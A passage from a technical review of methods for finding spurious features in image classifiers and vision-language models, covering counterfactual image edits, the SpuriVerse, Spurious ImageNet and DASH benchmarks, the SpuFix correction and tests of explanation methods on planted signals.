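| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All five differences had the same direction in real photographs as in generated ones, but their sizes changed. CLIP's difference for wine glasses shrank from 0.06 to 0.01, so the generated pictures may have exaggerated its reliance on the spurious feature. YOLOv8's difference for pedestrians doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. In real photographs, people on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera or less hidden than people elsewhere, which could contribute to the difference. The generated pictures are better evidence of the crosswalk's effect if the generator drew the people at similar sizes in both sets.

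The two best-known findings also differ in importance. CLIP's use of classrooms to recognize teachers may be reasonable, because the setting is often the main evidence in a photograph that someone is a teacher, as the pitch is for baseball players. Relying on crosswalks to recognize pedestrians is a more serious problem, because a driving system needs to detect people who cross elsewhere.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

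A visual counterfactual explanation doesn't need a hypothesis. It starts with one image and answers the question that *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) puts as "what minimal change to this image would flip the model's prediction?" In symbols, for an image x and a classifier f, the search looks for

the x′ closest to x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ looks like a real image

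Without the last condition, the search could return an adversarial example, an image with a tiny change, often resembling random noise, that alters the prediction. A person can learn nothing from this change about the features the model uses. In a useful counterfactual explanation, a person can see and name what changed.

Delzer and Bender give an example from their smile classifier, which relied on a watermark. In one portrait, the search for counterfactuals changed the mouth so that the person was smiling. In another, it left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder. They call the first edit a "true" counterfactual because it changed the correct label, and the second a "false" one because the correct label was still "not smiling". To find spurious features, one therefore looks for false counterfactuals.

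They also require that the change be easy to notice and affect only one concept, and that repeated searches on the same image reveal different features. Some of these requirements conflict, because the smallest change that flips a prediction may be too subtle for a person to see.

Recent methods keep the results realistic by using diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Many of these methods need a classifier that also works on noisy images, which *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* identifies as a weakness. The paper instead builds a classifier into the generator, an approach better suited to a new model than to checking an existing one.

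*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals to rank the features that an existing classifier relies on. For ordinary photographs, the method starts with 6,144 sparse features of CLIP and a generator that turns CLIP's representation back into a picture.

1. They fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the sparse features. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, and the features that remain are the candidates.
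2. For each image, they move one candidate to the highest or lowest value it takes in a validation set, whichever pushes the prediction towards the other class.
3. If the formula predicts that the decision will flip, the generator draws the edited picture.
4. They run the real classifier on the new picture and measure the feature again. A flip counts only if the decision changed and the feature moved in the intended direction.

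The method is up to 2,000 times faster than the best earlier one because it does not search for each edit step by step. It moves a feature to its highest or lowest observed value, so the edit is usually larger than necessary.

Bender and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. It found the already known graffiti feature and a new candidate, rail tracks, with 40 verified flips. The edited pictures also showed that the automatically assigned name "tracks" was imprecise, since the feature was a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the picture.

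Retraining the classifier on pictures in which only this feature was meant to change raised its average accuracy across groups with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, cutting its average error by about a fifth. The fourth step confirms that the intended feature changed, but it doesn't check whether anything else did.

### Edits that change more than intended

Image generators learn from pictures that contain correlations of their own. Li and colleagues found that their generator almost always drew a man when the prompt asked for "a person wearing a tie". Bender and colleagues show that some methods for changing the hair colour in a portrait also change the person's apparent gender. If a classifier's prediction flips after such an edit, either change could be the cause.

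This invented example shows how an edit that removes more than intended can produce a false finding. A classifier uses flowers but ignores feeders, and an editing program removes the feeders from 100 pictures of hummingbirds. In 60 of them, it also removes the flowers.

| What the edit removed | Pictures | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder only | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Feeder and flowers | 60 | 54 | 36 |
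| All | 100 | 90 | 72 |

Recognition doesn't fall at all for the 40 pictures where only the feeder disappeared, but someone has to examine the edited pictures to find this out. The overall drop of 18 points would otherwise look like clear evidence that the classifier relies on feeders.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, measured how many edited images pass human review. They used InstructPix2Pix, a text-guided editor, to change the apparent sex of people in 720 portraits from CelebA and 632 from LFW, another face dataset. Five people judged each pair of original and edited portraits, and the researchers kept the pairs that at least three judged correct. Only 230 CelebA pairs (32%) and 144 LFW pairs (23%) remained.

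Five other people then checked the remaining pairs and found that the sex had changed as intended in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. They also checked for unwanted changes to blond hair, grey hair and smiling, and found that these attributes had stayed the same in an average of 96.0% and 93.8% of cases respectively. Human filtering can therefore remove most of the obvious failures, but it also discards most of the pictures. Those that remain may be unusually easy to edit.

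The editor tended to remove make-up when it made a woman's face look more masculine. Rejecting every such picture would have left too few, so Jung and colleagues allowed the judges to accept changes in make-up. The filter controls only for attributes that the judges are told must stay the same, so a classifier that relied on make-up alone could still appear to rely on sex.

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) aims to prevent unwanted changes during editing. In its tests, editors guided only by text often changed unrelated attributes as well. The method gives the generator a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others, and trains it to keep the attributes separate. Changing a person's gender may still change their beard, because the graph links the two, but other attributes should stay the same. The attributes and their links must be known in advance, so the method can help test a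 suspected feature but cannot protect against a correlation that nobody has listed.

An agent can also detect some failures during its experiments. Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with blank ones, so the generator produced unrelated images. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials, and either changed its approach or ignored the unrelated images.

Unrelated pictures are easy to spot, so the researchers also tested a subtler fault. They took a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man, and changed "a person" in SAIA's prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found the reliance at every proportion, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men, because there were few pictures of women to show that the detector responded to them differently. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one detector and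 one well-known association.

### Checking real errors with generated pictures

The methods so far start from a model, a target or an image. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from mistakes that GPT-4o made on multiple-choice questions about pictures. For example, an umbrella in a sunny scene may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy. The researchers narrowed the mistakes down in several steps.

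1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 questions and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o examined the errors and proposed spurious features that could explain them, which left 1,717 cases.
3. Two of the researchers reviewed these and accepted 194, correcting the proposed features where necessary.
4. For each case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the spurious feature and one without it. Stable Diffusion drew ten pictures from each description. People checked the pictures and rewrote descriptions that had produced poor ones.
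5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all 20 pictures. The researchers kept a case if at least one model was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the feature.

This left 124 cases, which make up the SpuriVerse benchmark. Each includes the original picture and the ten generated pictures with the spurious feature.

The validation rule is lenient. With ten pictures in each set, a difference of 30 points is only three pictures, and a case passed if any of three models showed it. Suppose the feature had no effect, and each model answered correctly half the time on both sets. If all the answers were independent, a given model would show a gap this large 13% of the time, and at least one of the three would do so about 35% of the time. The actual pass rate was 64%, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the passes, but it may explain some.

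The two sets also come from separate descriptions, so they aren't edits of the same picture. Adding an umbrella to a description makes the scene more complicated, which could make the question harder even if the model doesn't associate umbrellas with rain.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The table gives the accuracy of seven of them, in percent. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same sources.

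| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

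All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original pictures. This is partly because the researchers chose pictures that GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models may make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and the best model, o4-mini, was right on only 51.5% of them.

Yang and colleagues attribute the performance gap between these pictures and the ordinary questions to the spurious features. But the ordinary questions are different and may be easier for other reasons. Comparing the generated pictures with and without the feature would be better evidence, but they used that comparison to select the cases, not to report how the 15 models performed.

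Some of the 124 cases fall outside the definition of a spurious feature used here. In 37.1% of the 124, the model responded to the most prominent thing in the scene, such as a jumping figure in the centre when the question was about someone in the corner. In others, it confused things that look alike, such as a mannequin and a person. Another 33.1% involve objects that often occur together, such as ski poles and skiing, and are closer to the example of the hummingbird and its feeder.

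Warning the models helped somewhat. Asking GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%. Training had a larger effect. After training on generated pictures from some of the cases, a small Qwen2.5-VL model improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on original pictures from cases it hadn't seen, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. The model may have learned to pay more attention to the whole scene, as the researchers suggest. It may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was wrong in the training pictures but is often right elsewhere.

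The newest models in these tests date from early 2025, but later studies suggest that newer or larger models aren't necessarily less affected. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) changed the context in pictures and found that nearly all the models it tested were susceptible to spurious correlations. The newer Qwen2.5-VL was sometimes much more susceptible than the older LLaVA-NeXT. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 publicly available models and found that the size and curation of the training data were more reliable predictors of robustness.

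## Showing that the feature alone triggers the prediction

The most direct test for a harmful spurious feature is to find ordinary photographs that show the feature without the object and check whether a model still predicts the object. These photographs contain no noise, masks or generated details that could affect the prediction. Covering the object with a plain box at least hides its outline, but Neuhaus and colleagues add that it can also hide much of the scene. Suitable photographs are hard to find, though, because datasets usually don't record which objects are missing from a picture.

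### Building Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues used the neural PCA components they had labelled as spurious to search OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs. A component's value α is the amount it adds to the logit of its class, so a photograph with a high α probably shows the feature.

1. **Choose features.** The researchers selected 100 of their 322 spurious features, each from a different class.
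2. **Filter by prediction.** They ran four classifiers: the robust ResNet-50 from the search and three ordinary networks (ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B). They kept a photograph if at least two of the four predicted the class.
3. **Rank.** They sorted the remaining photographs by α.
4. **Check by eye.** Two people labelled the top photographs "in" if they showed the object, "out" if they showed only the feature, and "trash" if they showed no object and looked too unlike the feature.
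5. **Collect.** They kept 75 photographs per class that both people had labelled "out", or 7,500 in total.

For the examples illustrated in the paper, the researchers had used a stricter rule that required all four classifiers to predict the class. Among the top 625 photographs for each class, the number that passed ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car". Many of the 77 showed red flowers, because the component responds to both red flowers and hummingbird feeders, and OpenImages contains few feeders. The "hummingbird" part of the dataset therefore tests reliance on feeders and red flowers together. Other classes have a single clear feature, such as the US flag for "flagpole", a storefront for "bookshop" and handwriting for "quill".

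### The spurious score

Every photograph in Spurious ImageNet has already misled at least two of the four classifiers, so counting errors would reveal little about those four. Neuhaus and colleagues instead compare the photographs with ImageNet's validation images of the class:

spurious score = share of pairs in which the true image gets a higher probability for the class than the feature-only image

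Statisticians call this measure the AUC, or area under the curve. With 50 validation images and 75 feature-only images, each class has 3,750 pairs. A score of 1 means every validation image outscores every feature-only image, and 0.5 means the model can't separate the two groups. The overall score is the average over the 100 classes.

The invented example below has four pictures of hummingbirds and three of empty feeders, which make 12 hummingbird-feeder pairs. The last column shows how many feeder pictures have a "hummingbird" probability above 0.5, which guarantees that the model labels them "hummingbird".

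| Model | Probabilities for hummingbirds | Probabilities for empty feeders | Pairs won | Score | Feeders above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.30, 0.10 | 10 | 0.83 | 1 |
| F | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 12 | 1.00 | 3 |
| G | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 | 7 | 0.58 | 0 |

For Model E, the hummingbirds at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than all three feeders, and the other two each score higher than two feeders, so the bird scores higher in 10 of the 12 bird-feeder pairs. Model F has a perfect score even though it labels every feeder "hummingbird", because it is slightly more confident about the birds. Model G gives every feeder a low probability but has the lowest score because it fails to recognise two of the birds.

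Real models show the same problem as Model F. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.93 for "quill" but labelled most of the photographs of handwriting "quill" (the paper gives both 71% and 76%). It scored 0.69 for "puck" and gave that label to 100% of the corresponding photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues explain that the puck is tiny or invisible in many training pictures, so the model has learned to recognise the players and the edge of the rink instead.

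The score partly addresses the objection that a classifier has to choose some class for a picture of an empty feeder. If the model predicts hummingbird with a low probability, it ranks few pairs wrongly, provided that it gives real hummingbirds a higher probability.

### Larger training sets

Neuhaus and colleagues tested dozens of networks, all from 2023 or earlier. The table shows a selection. "Fine-tuned" means that the network's developers trained it first on the larger collection and then on the usual 1,000 classes.

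| Training data | Network | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | VOLO-D5, a transformer | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned | ConvNeXt-L | 87.0% | 0.910 |
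| ImageNet-21k, not fine-tuned | ConvNeXt-L | Not measured | 0.943 |
| A billion Instagram pictures, fine-tuned | ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.850 |
| LAION-2B, captioned web pictures, fine-tuned | CLIP ViT-L, a transformer | 88.2% | 0.912 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised ConvNeXt-L's score from 0.803 to 0.910. Its accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, so better object recognition probably explains little of the improvement. ImageNet-21k's separate classes for flags, feeders and eucalyptus are a more likely explanation.

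More training images alone don't have the same effect. A ResNet-50 also trained on a billion Instagram images scored 0.850, nearly identical to the score of one trained only on ImageNet. An EfficientNet-B5 improved from about 0.83 to 0.924 with additional training on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, but its training method also changed, so the size of the collection may not be the reason.

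Some of the benefit disappears in fine-tuning, when the network returns to a set of labels with no class for feeders or flags. ConvNeXt-L fell from 0.943 to 0.910. Neuhaus and colleagues describe this drop as the general pattern, though in their results Swin-B, a transformer, rose from 0.808 to 0.877. Scores from before and after fine-tuning are not strictly comparable, because the network first divides its probability among 21,000 classes, many more than it has afterward.

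The average also doesn't show that some classes hardly improve. The classes "bakery", "flagpole", "wing" and "pole" remained difficult after fine-tuning from ImageNet-21k, with scores as low as 0.5 for some networks.

### Removing the component's contribution

If a neural PCA component carries a network's reliance on feeders, removing the component's contribution should make the network less likely to label an empty feeder "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues do this with a method called SpuFix:

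new logit of class k = old logit − sum of the positive α values of the class's spurious components

It requires no retraining or new labels. In the invented feeder example used to explain neural PCA, the first component combined the petal and glass neurons.

| Picture | α of feeder component | Old logit | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at feeder, close | +7 | 18 | 11 |
| Hummingbird alone, close | −7 | 4 | 4 |
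| Empty feeder | +7 | 9 | 2 |

SpuFix lowers the empty feeder's score from above that of the lone hummingbird to below it. But it leaves negative values unchanged, so the lone hummingbird still loses 7 points for having no feeder. The difference between the hummingbirds with and without a feeder therefore shrinks only from 14 points to 7. This means the method does more to prevent false detections than to help a network recognise birds in unusual places.

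On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the spurious score from 0.630 to 0.763 and improved it in 95 of the 100 classes. "Bookshop" rose from 0.332 to 0.932 and "flagpole" from 0.279 to 0.819. Before the change, pictures of flags without a pole usually scored higher for "flagpole" than pictures of flagpoles. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 percentage points, or about 300 of the 50,000 validation images. The researchers consider some of this loss desirable, because the network had been classifying some pictures correctly from the surroundings alone.

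Subtracting a positive number from a logit always lowers that class's probability, so a lower probability would be weak evidence by itself. The spurious score is more informative because it depends on how the pictures are ordered. If SpuFix lowered the hummingbird logit equally for every picture, the order and the score would stay the same. The score rises only when SpuFix lowers the logit more for the feature-only pictures than for the true images.

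But the dataset makes such a result likely, because its photographs came from the top of a ranking by α and were bound to lose a lot when SpuFix removed α. To avoid this circularity, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten new pictures for each of three classes without using any model to choose them, then ran the robust ResNet-50 on them with and without SpuFix.

| Class and feature shown | Labelled as the class, before | After | Mean probability, before | After |
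|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, feeder | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gondola, buildings by a canal | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole, US flag | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

False detections fell from 21 of the 30 pictures to 7. This is good evidence that the components account for much of this network's reliance on the three features. The remaining false detections suggest that other components account for some of it too.

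SpuFix also works on other networks, but it first has to find a matching direction in each one. For every training image x of the class, the researchers take the other network's weighted feature vector minus its class average, multiply it by the α that the robust network gives the same image, and add up the results:

matching direction ∝ Σ α(x) × (ψ(x) − m)

The sum points in the direction in which the other network's values most closely track the robust network's feeder component. The improvements were smaller, from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L, from 0.910 to 0.913 for its ImageNet-21k version, and from 0.748 to 0.795 for ResNet-101, while accuracy hardly changed. The matching direction may capture only part of what a network uses, so a small improvement doesn't show that the network barely relies on the feature.

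### Selected failures

Spurious ImageNet proves that the failures exist, but it can't show how common they are. Suppose OpenImages contained 10,000 pictures of graffiti without a freight car. The search could fill its quota of 75 whether the classifiers labelled 100 of those pictures "freight car" or 9,000, so the dataset would look much the same in both cases.

The selection may also affect comparisons between networks. ConvNeXt-B, which was one of the networks used to choose the photographs, scored 0.802, while the ordinary ResNet-50, which wasn't, scored 0.851 despite being less accurate on ImageNet. But selection can't explain all such differences, because ResNet-101 wasn't used either and scored only 0.748. The robust ResNet-50 is at the greatest disadvantage, since it supplied the components, the ranking and one of the four votes.

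The 30 pictures collected without a model give a better idea of frequency. The robust network failed on 21 of them, which suggests that the problem is common for those three features, at least in that network. But ten pictures per class is very few, and the researchers chose three classes they already knew had a problem. Hosseini and colleagues tested vision-language models on the same 100 classes without selecting pictures by whether a model failed on them. For each class, they drew 5,000 random ImageNet pictures from the other 99.

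### Searching the web for false detections

In *DASH* (2025), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein extended the search to vision-language models. These models can answer "no" when asked whether a picture contains an object, so a wrong "yes" can't be explained by having to choose the nearest available class. The search covers ReLAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web images, and runs separately for each object and model.

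1. **Write text queries.** Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, describes 50 scenes that might mislead a model about the object, without including the object or any part of it. A follow-up prompt asks it to correct duplicates and accidental mentions.
2. **Optimise image queries.** An image generator draws each scene. The program then adjusts the generator's inputs over 25 steps, so that the vision-language model becomes more likely to answer "yes" while an object detector continues to find no object. The best picture becomes a query.
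3. **Explore.** The program retrieves web images that resemble each text or image query. It keeps an image only if the vision-language model says that the object is there and the detector's confidence is no higher than 0.1.
4. **Exploit.** Each surviving image becomes a new query, and the program filters the results in the same way. It also removes near-copies.
5. **Cluster.** The program groups images that look alike, so that each cluster represents one kind of mistake.

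DASH-LLM uses text queries alone, and DASH-OPT uses optimised images. Optimising one query takes about a minute on a high-end processor, so 50 queries for each of 380 objects take roughly 11 to 13 days per model.

The search uses the generated pictures only as queries, so every mistake it reports is on an existing web image. Across 380 objects and three models (PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT), it found more than 19,000 clusters with 950,000 images, an average of about 17 clusters and 830 images per object-model pair.

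Some of the text-based results resemble those for ImageNet classifiers. PaliGemma reported a fireboat in pictures of police water cannons, and one LLaVA-NeXT model reported a fountain pen in pictures of handwriting. The optimised queries led to less obvious mistakes. One query initially showed a shelf of scented lotions and ended up showing a shop selling bath bombs, and PaliGemma reported a bathtub in real pictures of bath bombs. For "Baumkuchen", a German layered cake, text queries gave 17 clusters for the other LLaVA-NeXT model and optimised queries gave 40, including a cluster of 111 pictures of fountain pens.

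Not all of these clusters show spurious features in the sense used here. Nobody has shown that fountain pens often appear with Baumkuchen. PaliGemma also detected a "puck" in pictures of stacked oranges, perhaps because of their shape, and a LLaVA-NeXT model detected a "beehive" in portraits of women, perhaps because the word also names a hairstyle. Many of the pictures for "ptarmigan", a bird, showed mountains. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned this from captions, since several peaks and ridges are named after the bird. DASH finds pictures that trigger a false detection, but someone still has to work out the cause.

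The selection effect applies here too. The 950,000 images are only those on which the models failed, and the total depends on how much of the web the program searched. This number therefore doesn't show that the models would fail on most pictures of handwriting or water cannons.

### The detector in place of a human judge

The 950,000 images are too many to check by hand, so the search relies on OWLv2, the detector SpurLens also uses, to establish that the object is absent. To test the detector, Augustin and colleagues checked ten random DASH-OPT images per object for PaliGemma. The object was visible in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. If the same rates held for the whole collection, about 49,000 images would contain the object and another 74,000 would be ambiguous.

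OWLv2's errors were concentrated in a few objects. It didn't count trucks or vans as cars, missed plush mice and coloured eggs, and overlooked mountain bikes that were very small in the picture. A cluster for one of these objects may therefore contain many correct answers, while clusters for most other objects contain none.

The detector can also make the search miss real failures. If OWLv2 detected a hummingbird in every picture of a feeder, DASH would discard all the pictures of feeders without birds. The strict threshold of 0.1 keeps more images that contain the object out of the results, but it also makes this error more likely. DASH is therefore least able to find spurious features that mislead both the detector and the model under study.

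Existing benchmarks have similar labelling problems. POPE, a widely used set of yes-or-no questions about COCO pictures, includes 4,500 questions about absent objects. According to the labels, PaliGemma wrongly answered "yes" to only 137 of them. Augustin and colleagues checked those pictures and found that 35 did contain the object and 31 were ambiguous, which left 71 clear errors. PaliGemma does well on POPE because the benchmark contains few misleading pictures. For several of the DASH mistakes, the researchers looked up the most similar pictures in COCO and in Objects365, which has 1.7 million pictures, and PaliGemma made no mistakes on them.

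Rewording the question doesn't remove the failures. Across a range of alternative wordings, the two LLaVA-NeXT models still answered "yes" for an average of 79% to 84% of the images. PaliGemma averaged 69% to 74%, but its rate on the DASH-OPT images was only 28% when the question was "Is [object] in the image?", the form used in its training. That training evidently made the error less likely with this wording, but the improvement didn't carry over to less similar ones.

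### Newer models on DASH-B

Augustin and colleagues turned part of the collection into a benchmark called DASH-B. They kept images that also misled two stronger models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B, and two people confirmed that the object was absent. The benchmark has 1,341 of these images, covering 70 objects, and an equal number of Flickr pictures that do contain the objects, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

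| Model | DASH-B accuracy | Correct when absent | Correct when present | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3% | 77.0% | 95.7% | 84.2% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 77.5% | 57.3% | 97.8% | 90.6% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 74.1% | 50.3% | 97.8% | 90.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 71.7% | 47.2% | 96.2% | 90.6% |
| Ovis2-8B | 71.4% | 44.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 62.0% | 26.4% | 97.7% | 87.2% |
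| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 53.7% | 10.4% | 96.9% | 87.6% |

PaliGemma and LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna are at a disadvantage because the search targeted them. The other five were not used to choose the images, so their errors show that the failures transfer between models. InternVL2.5-78B reported an absent object in half of the pictures. GPT-4o-mini has the best result on DASH-B and the worst on POPE, while Ovis2-8B is the best of these models on POPE but fifth on DASH-B. Good performance on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor guide to performance on misleading ones. The absolute figures are less informative because the benchmark contains only pictures that had already misled at least three models.

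In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models and also trained each one to reject questions with one wrong detail, such as a yellow bumper on a car whose bumper is chrome.

| Model | DASH accuracy, before training | After | POPE accuracy, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 58.0% | 57.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 74.6% | 76.6% | 86.4% |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | 68.3% | 74.5% | 88.6% |
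| InternVL-3.5 14B | 55.8% | 61.3% | 89.5% |

The 14-billion-parameter InternVL-3.5 did much worse than the smaller version, and only slightly better than a model that always answers "yes". Both InternVL-3.5 models also scored below the older InternVL2.5-8B, although the two studies may have run the test differently. These are all fairly small models from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

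The training helped three of the four models even though it used no DASH images. RLAIF-V, another method for reducing false reports, lowered its base model's DASH accuracy from 79.0% to 76.3%, although it made the model's free-form descriptions more reliable. Training that improves a model's descriptions therefore doesn't necessarily make it better at reporting that an object is absent.

### Training on the failures

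Augustin and colleagues also tested whether they could correct PaliGemma by training it on the images it had failed on. For each object, they used 200 misleading images, with the answer "no", and 400 images that contained the object. They held back one cluster per object for testing. On these unseen clusters, the model's accuracy rose from 0% to 77.7%. The initial accuracy had to be 0% because the search had kept only images that the model got wrong.

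A model could achieve this by answering "no" more often in general, and to some extent this one did. Its recognition of objects that were present fell from 81.1% to 76.0%, mostly because of Objects365, where objects are often small. The web images used as positive examples usually showed the object prominently. When the researchers replaced some of them with pictures from Objects365 itself, recognition rose to 85.1%, but accuracy on the unseen clusters was only 57.6%. This version is better evidence that the model had learned to distinguish the objects from the misleading scenes, since it improved on both kinds of picture. It lost about one percentage point on two tests of general questions about images.

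The same version improved less on DASH-B, where its rate of correct "no" answers rose from 26.4% to 45.9%. This may be partly because of how the researchers selected the images. To make sure that the training images didn't contain the object, they used only those for which Llama 3.2 and Qwen2-VL both answered "no". DASH-B contains only images for which both answered "yes", so it tested PaliGemma on mistakes that these stronger models also make, which the training images didn't include.

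## Measuring false findings and missed features

A search for spurious features can report a feature that the model doesn't use, which is a false alarm, or overlook one that it does use, which is a miss. Researchers can't count either kind of mistake on a real dataset, because they don't have a complete list of the features the model relies on. If a search of ImageNet returns nothing for "badger", the class may have no spurious feature, or the search may have missed one. Researchers get around this by planting a feature. They train one network on data in which the feature marks a class and another on clean data, so a good method should report the feature for the first network only. SAIA's benchmark of 130 models and Delzer and Bender's evaluation of SpRAy both used known answers in this way.

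### Explanations tested on planted signals

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether common explanation methods would reveal a spurious feature to someone who didn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to images for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. Each signal appeared in only one class. For example, the tag appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

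The researchers first confirmed that the networks used the signals by adding a signal to images that the network had not assigned to the marked class and counting how often the prediction switched to that class. A network counted as reliant if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. The test therefore covers only very strong reliance, and weaker reliance is probably harder to detect.

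They tested three families of explanation:

- Heatmaps, made in four ways. The simplest, the gradient, measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the class score. The others were SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop.
- Concept tests. A person supplies example images of a concept, such as a tag or a wrist bone, and a method called TCAV measures how strongly the class score responds to that concept inside the network.
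- Rankings of training images, which estimate how much each training image affected the network's error on a given test image.

The researchers used a similarity score to measure how closely the heatmap of a network that relied on the planted signal matched an ideal heatmap marking only that signal. A score of 1 means the heatmaps are identical, scores above 0.75 are high, and scores from 0.2 to 0.4 are weak. The researchers also compared the ideal heatmap with that of a clean network shown the same signal, where a close match is a false alarm.

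| Heatmap method | Hands: uses tag | Hands: clean, shown tag | Hands: uses blur | Dogs: uses tag | Dogs: clean, shown tag | Dogs: uses blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

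The heatmaps marked the tag whether or not the network used it. With the gradient method on dog images, heatmaps from the clean network matched the tag slightly better than those from the network that relied on it. The heatmaps barely showed the blur, even though the measure assumes the person already knows where to look.

The researchers compared the two networks' heatmaps on images without the signal, to imitate someone who doesn't know about it. High similarity would mean that nothing looks wrong. For the tag, Guided Backprop scored between 0.64 and 0.75, and the other methods between 0.32 and 0.42. The second range is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so those heatmaps did differ. But two clean networks trained separately may also produce different heatmaps, and a person couldn't tell from a difference that the cause is a missing tag.

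Concept tests did better. When the researchers tested for each feature, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on blur. It gave no false positives on clean networks. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the hand, showed no detectable difference between reliant and clean networks, so someone who tested only anatomy would have missed the reliance. The researchers also tried segmenting images automatically and using the segments as concepts. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and didn't work for stripes or blur.

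A person also needs to know the signal to find it with rankings of training images. If they pick a test image with a tag, the top-ranked training images tend to have tags too. A common check on such rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class. This share rose when the network relied on the planted signal, so the check could make a person more confident in a faulty network.

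Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for the reliant classifier was 4. Among people who weren't warned about spurious signals, it was 3 with each kind of explanation, so the explanations made them more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The rankings of training images also lowered the clean classifier's rating to 3. Among people who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected the reliant classifier, with a median rating of 2.

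### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information about spurious features even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier learned from the explanations of 140 of these networks and was tested on the other 60. It had to judge from a single explanation whether a network relied on the signal, and guessing would be right half the time.

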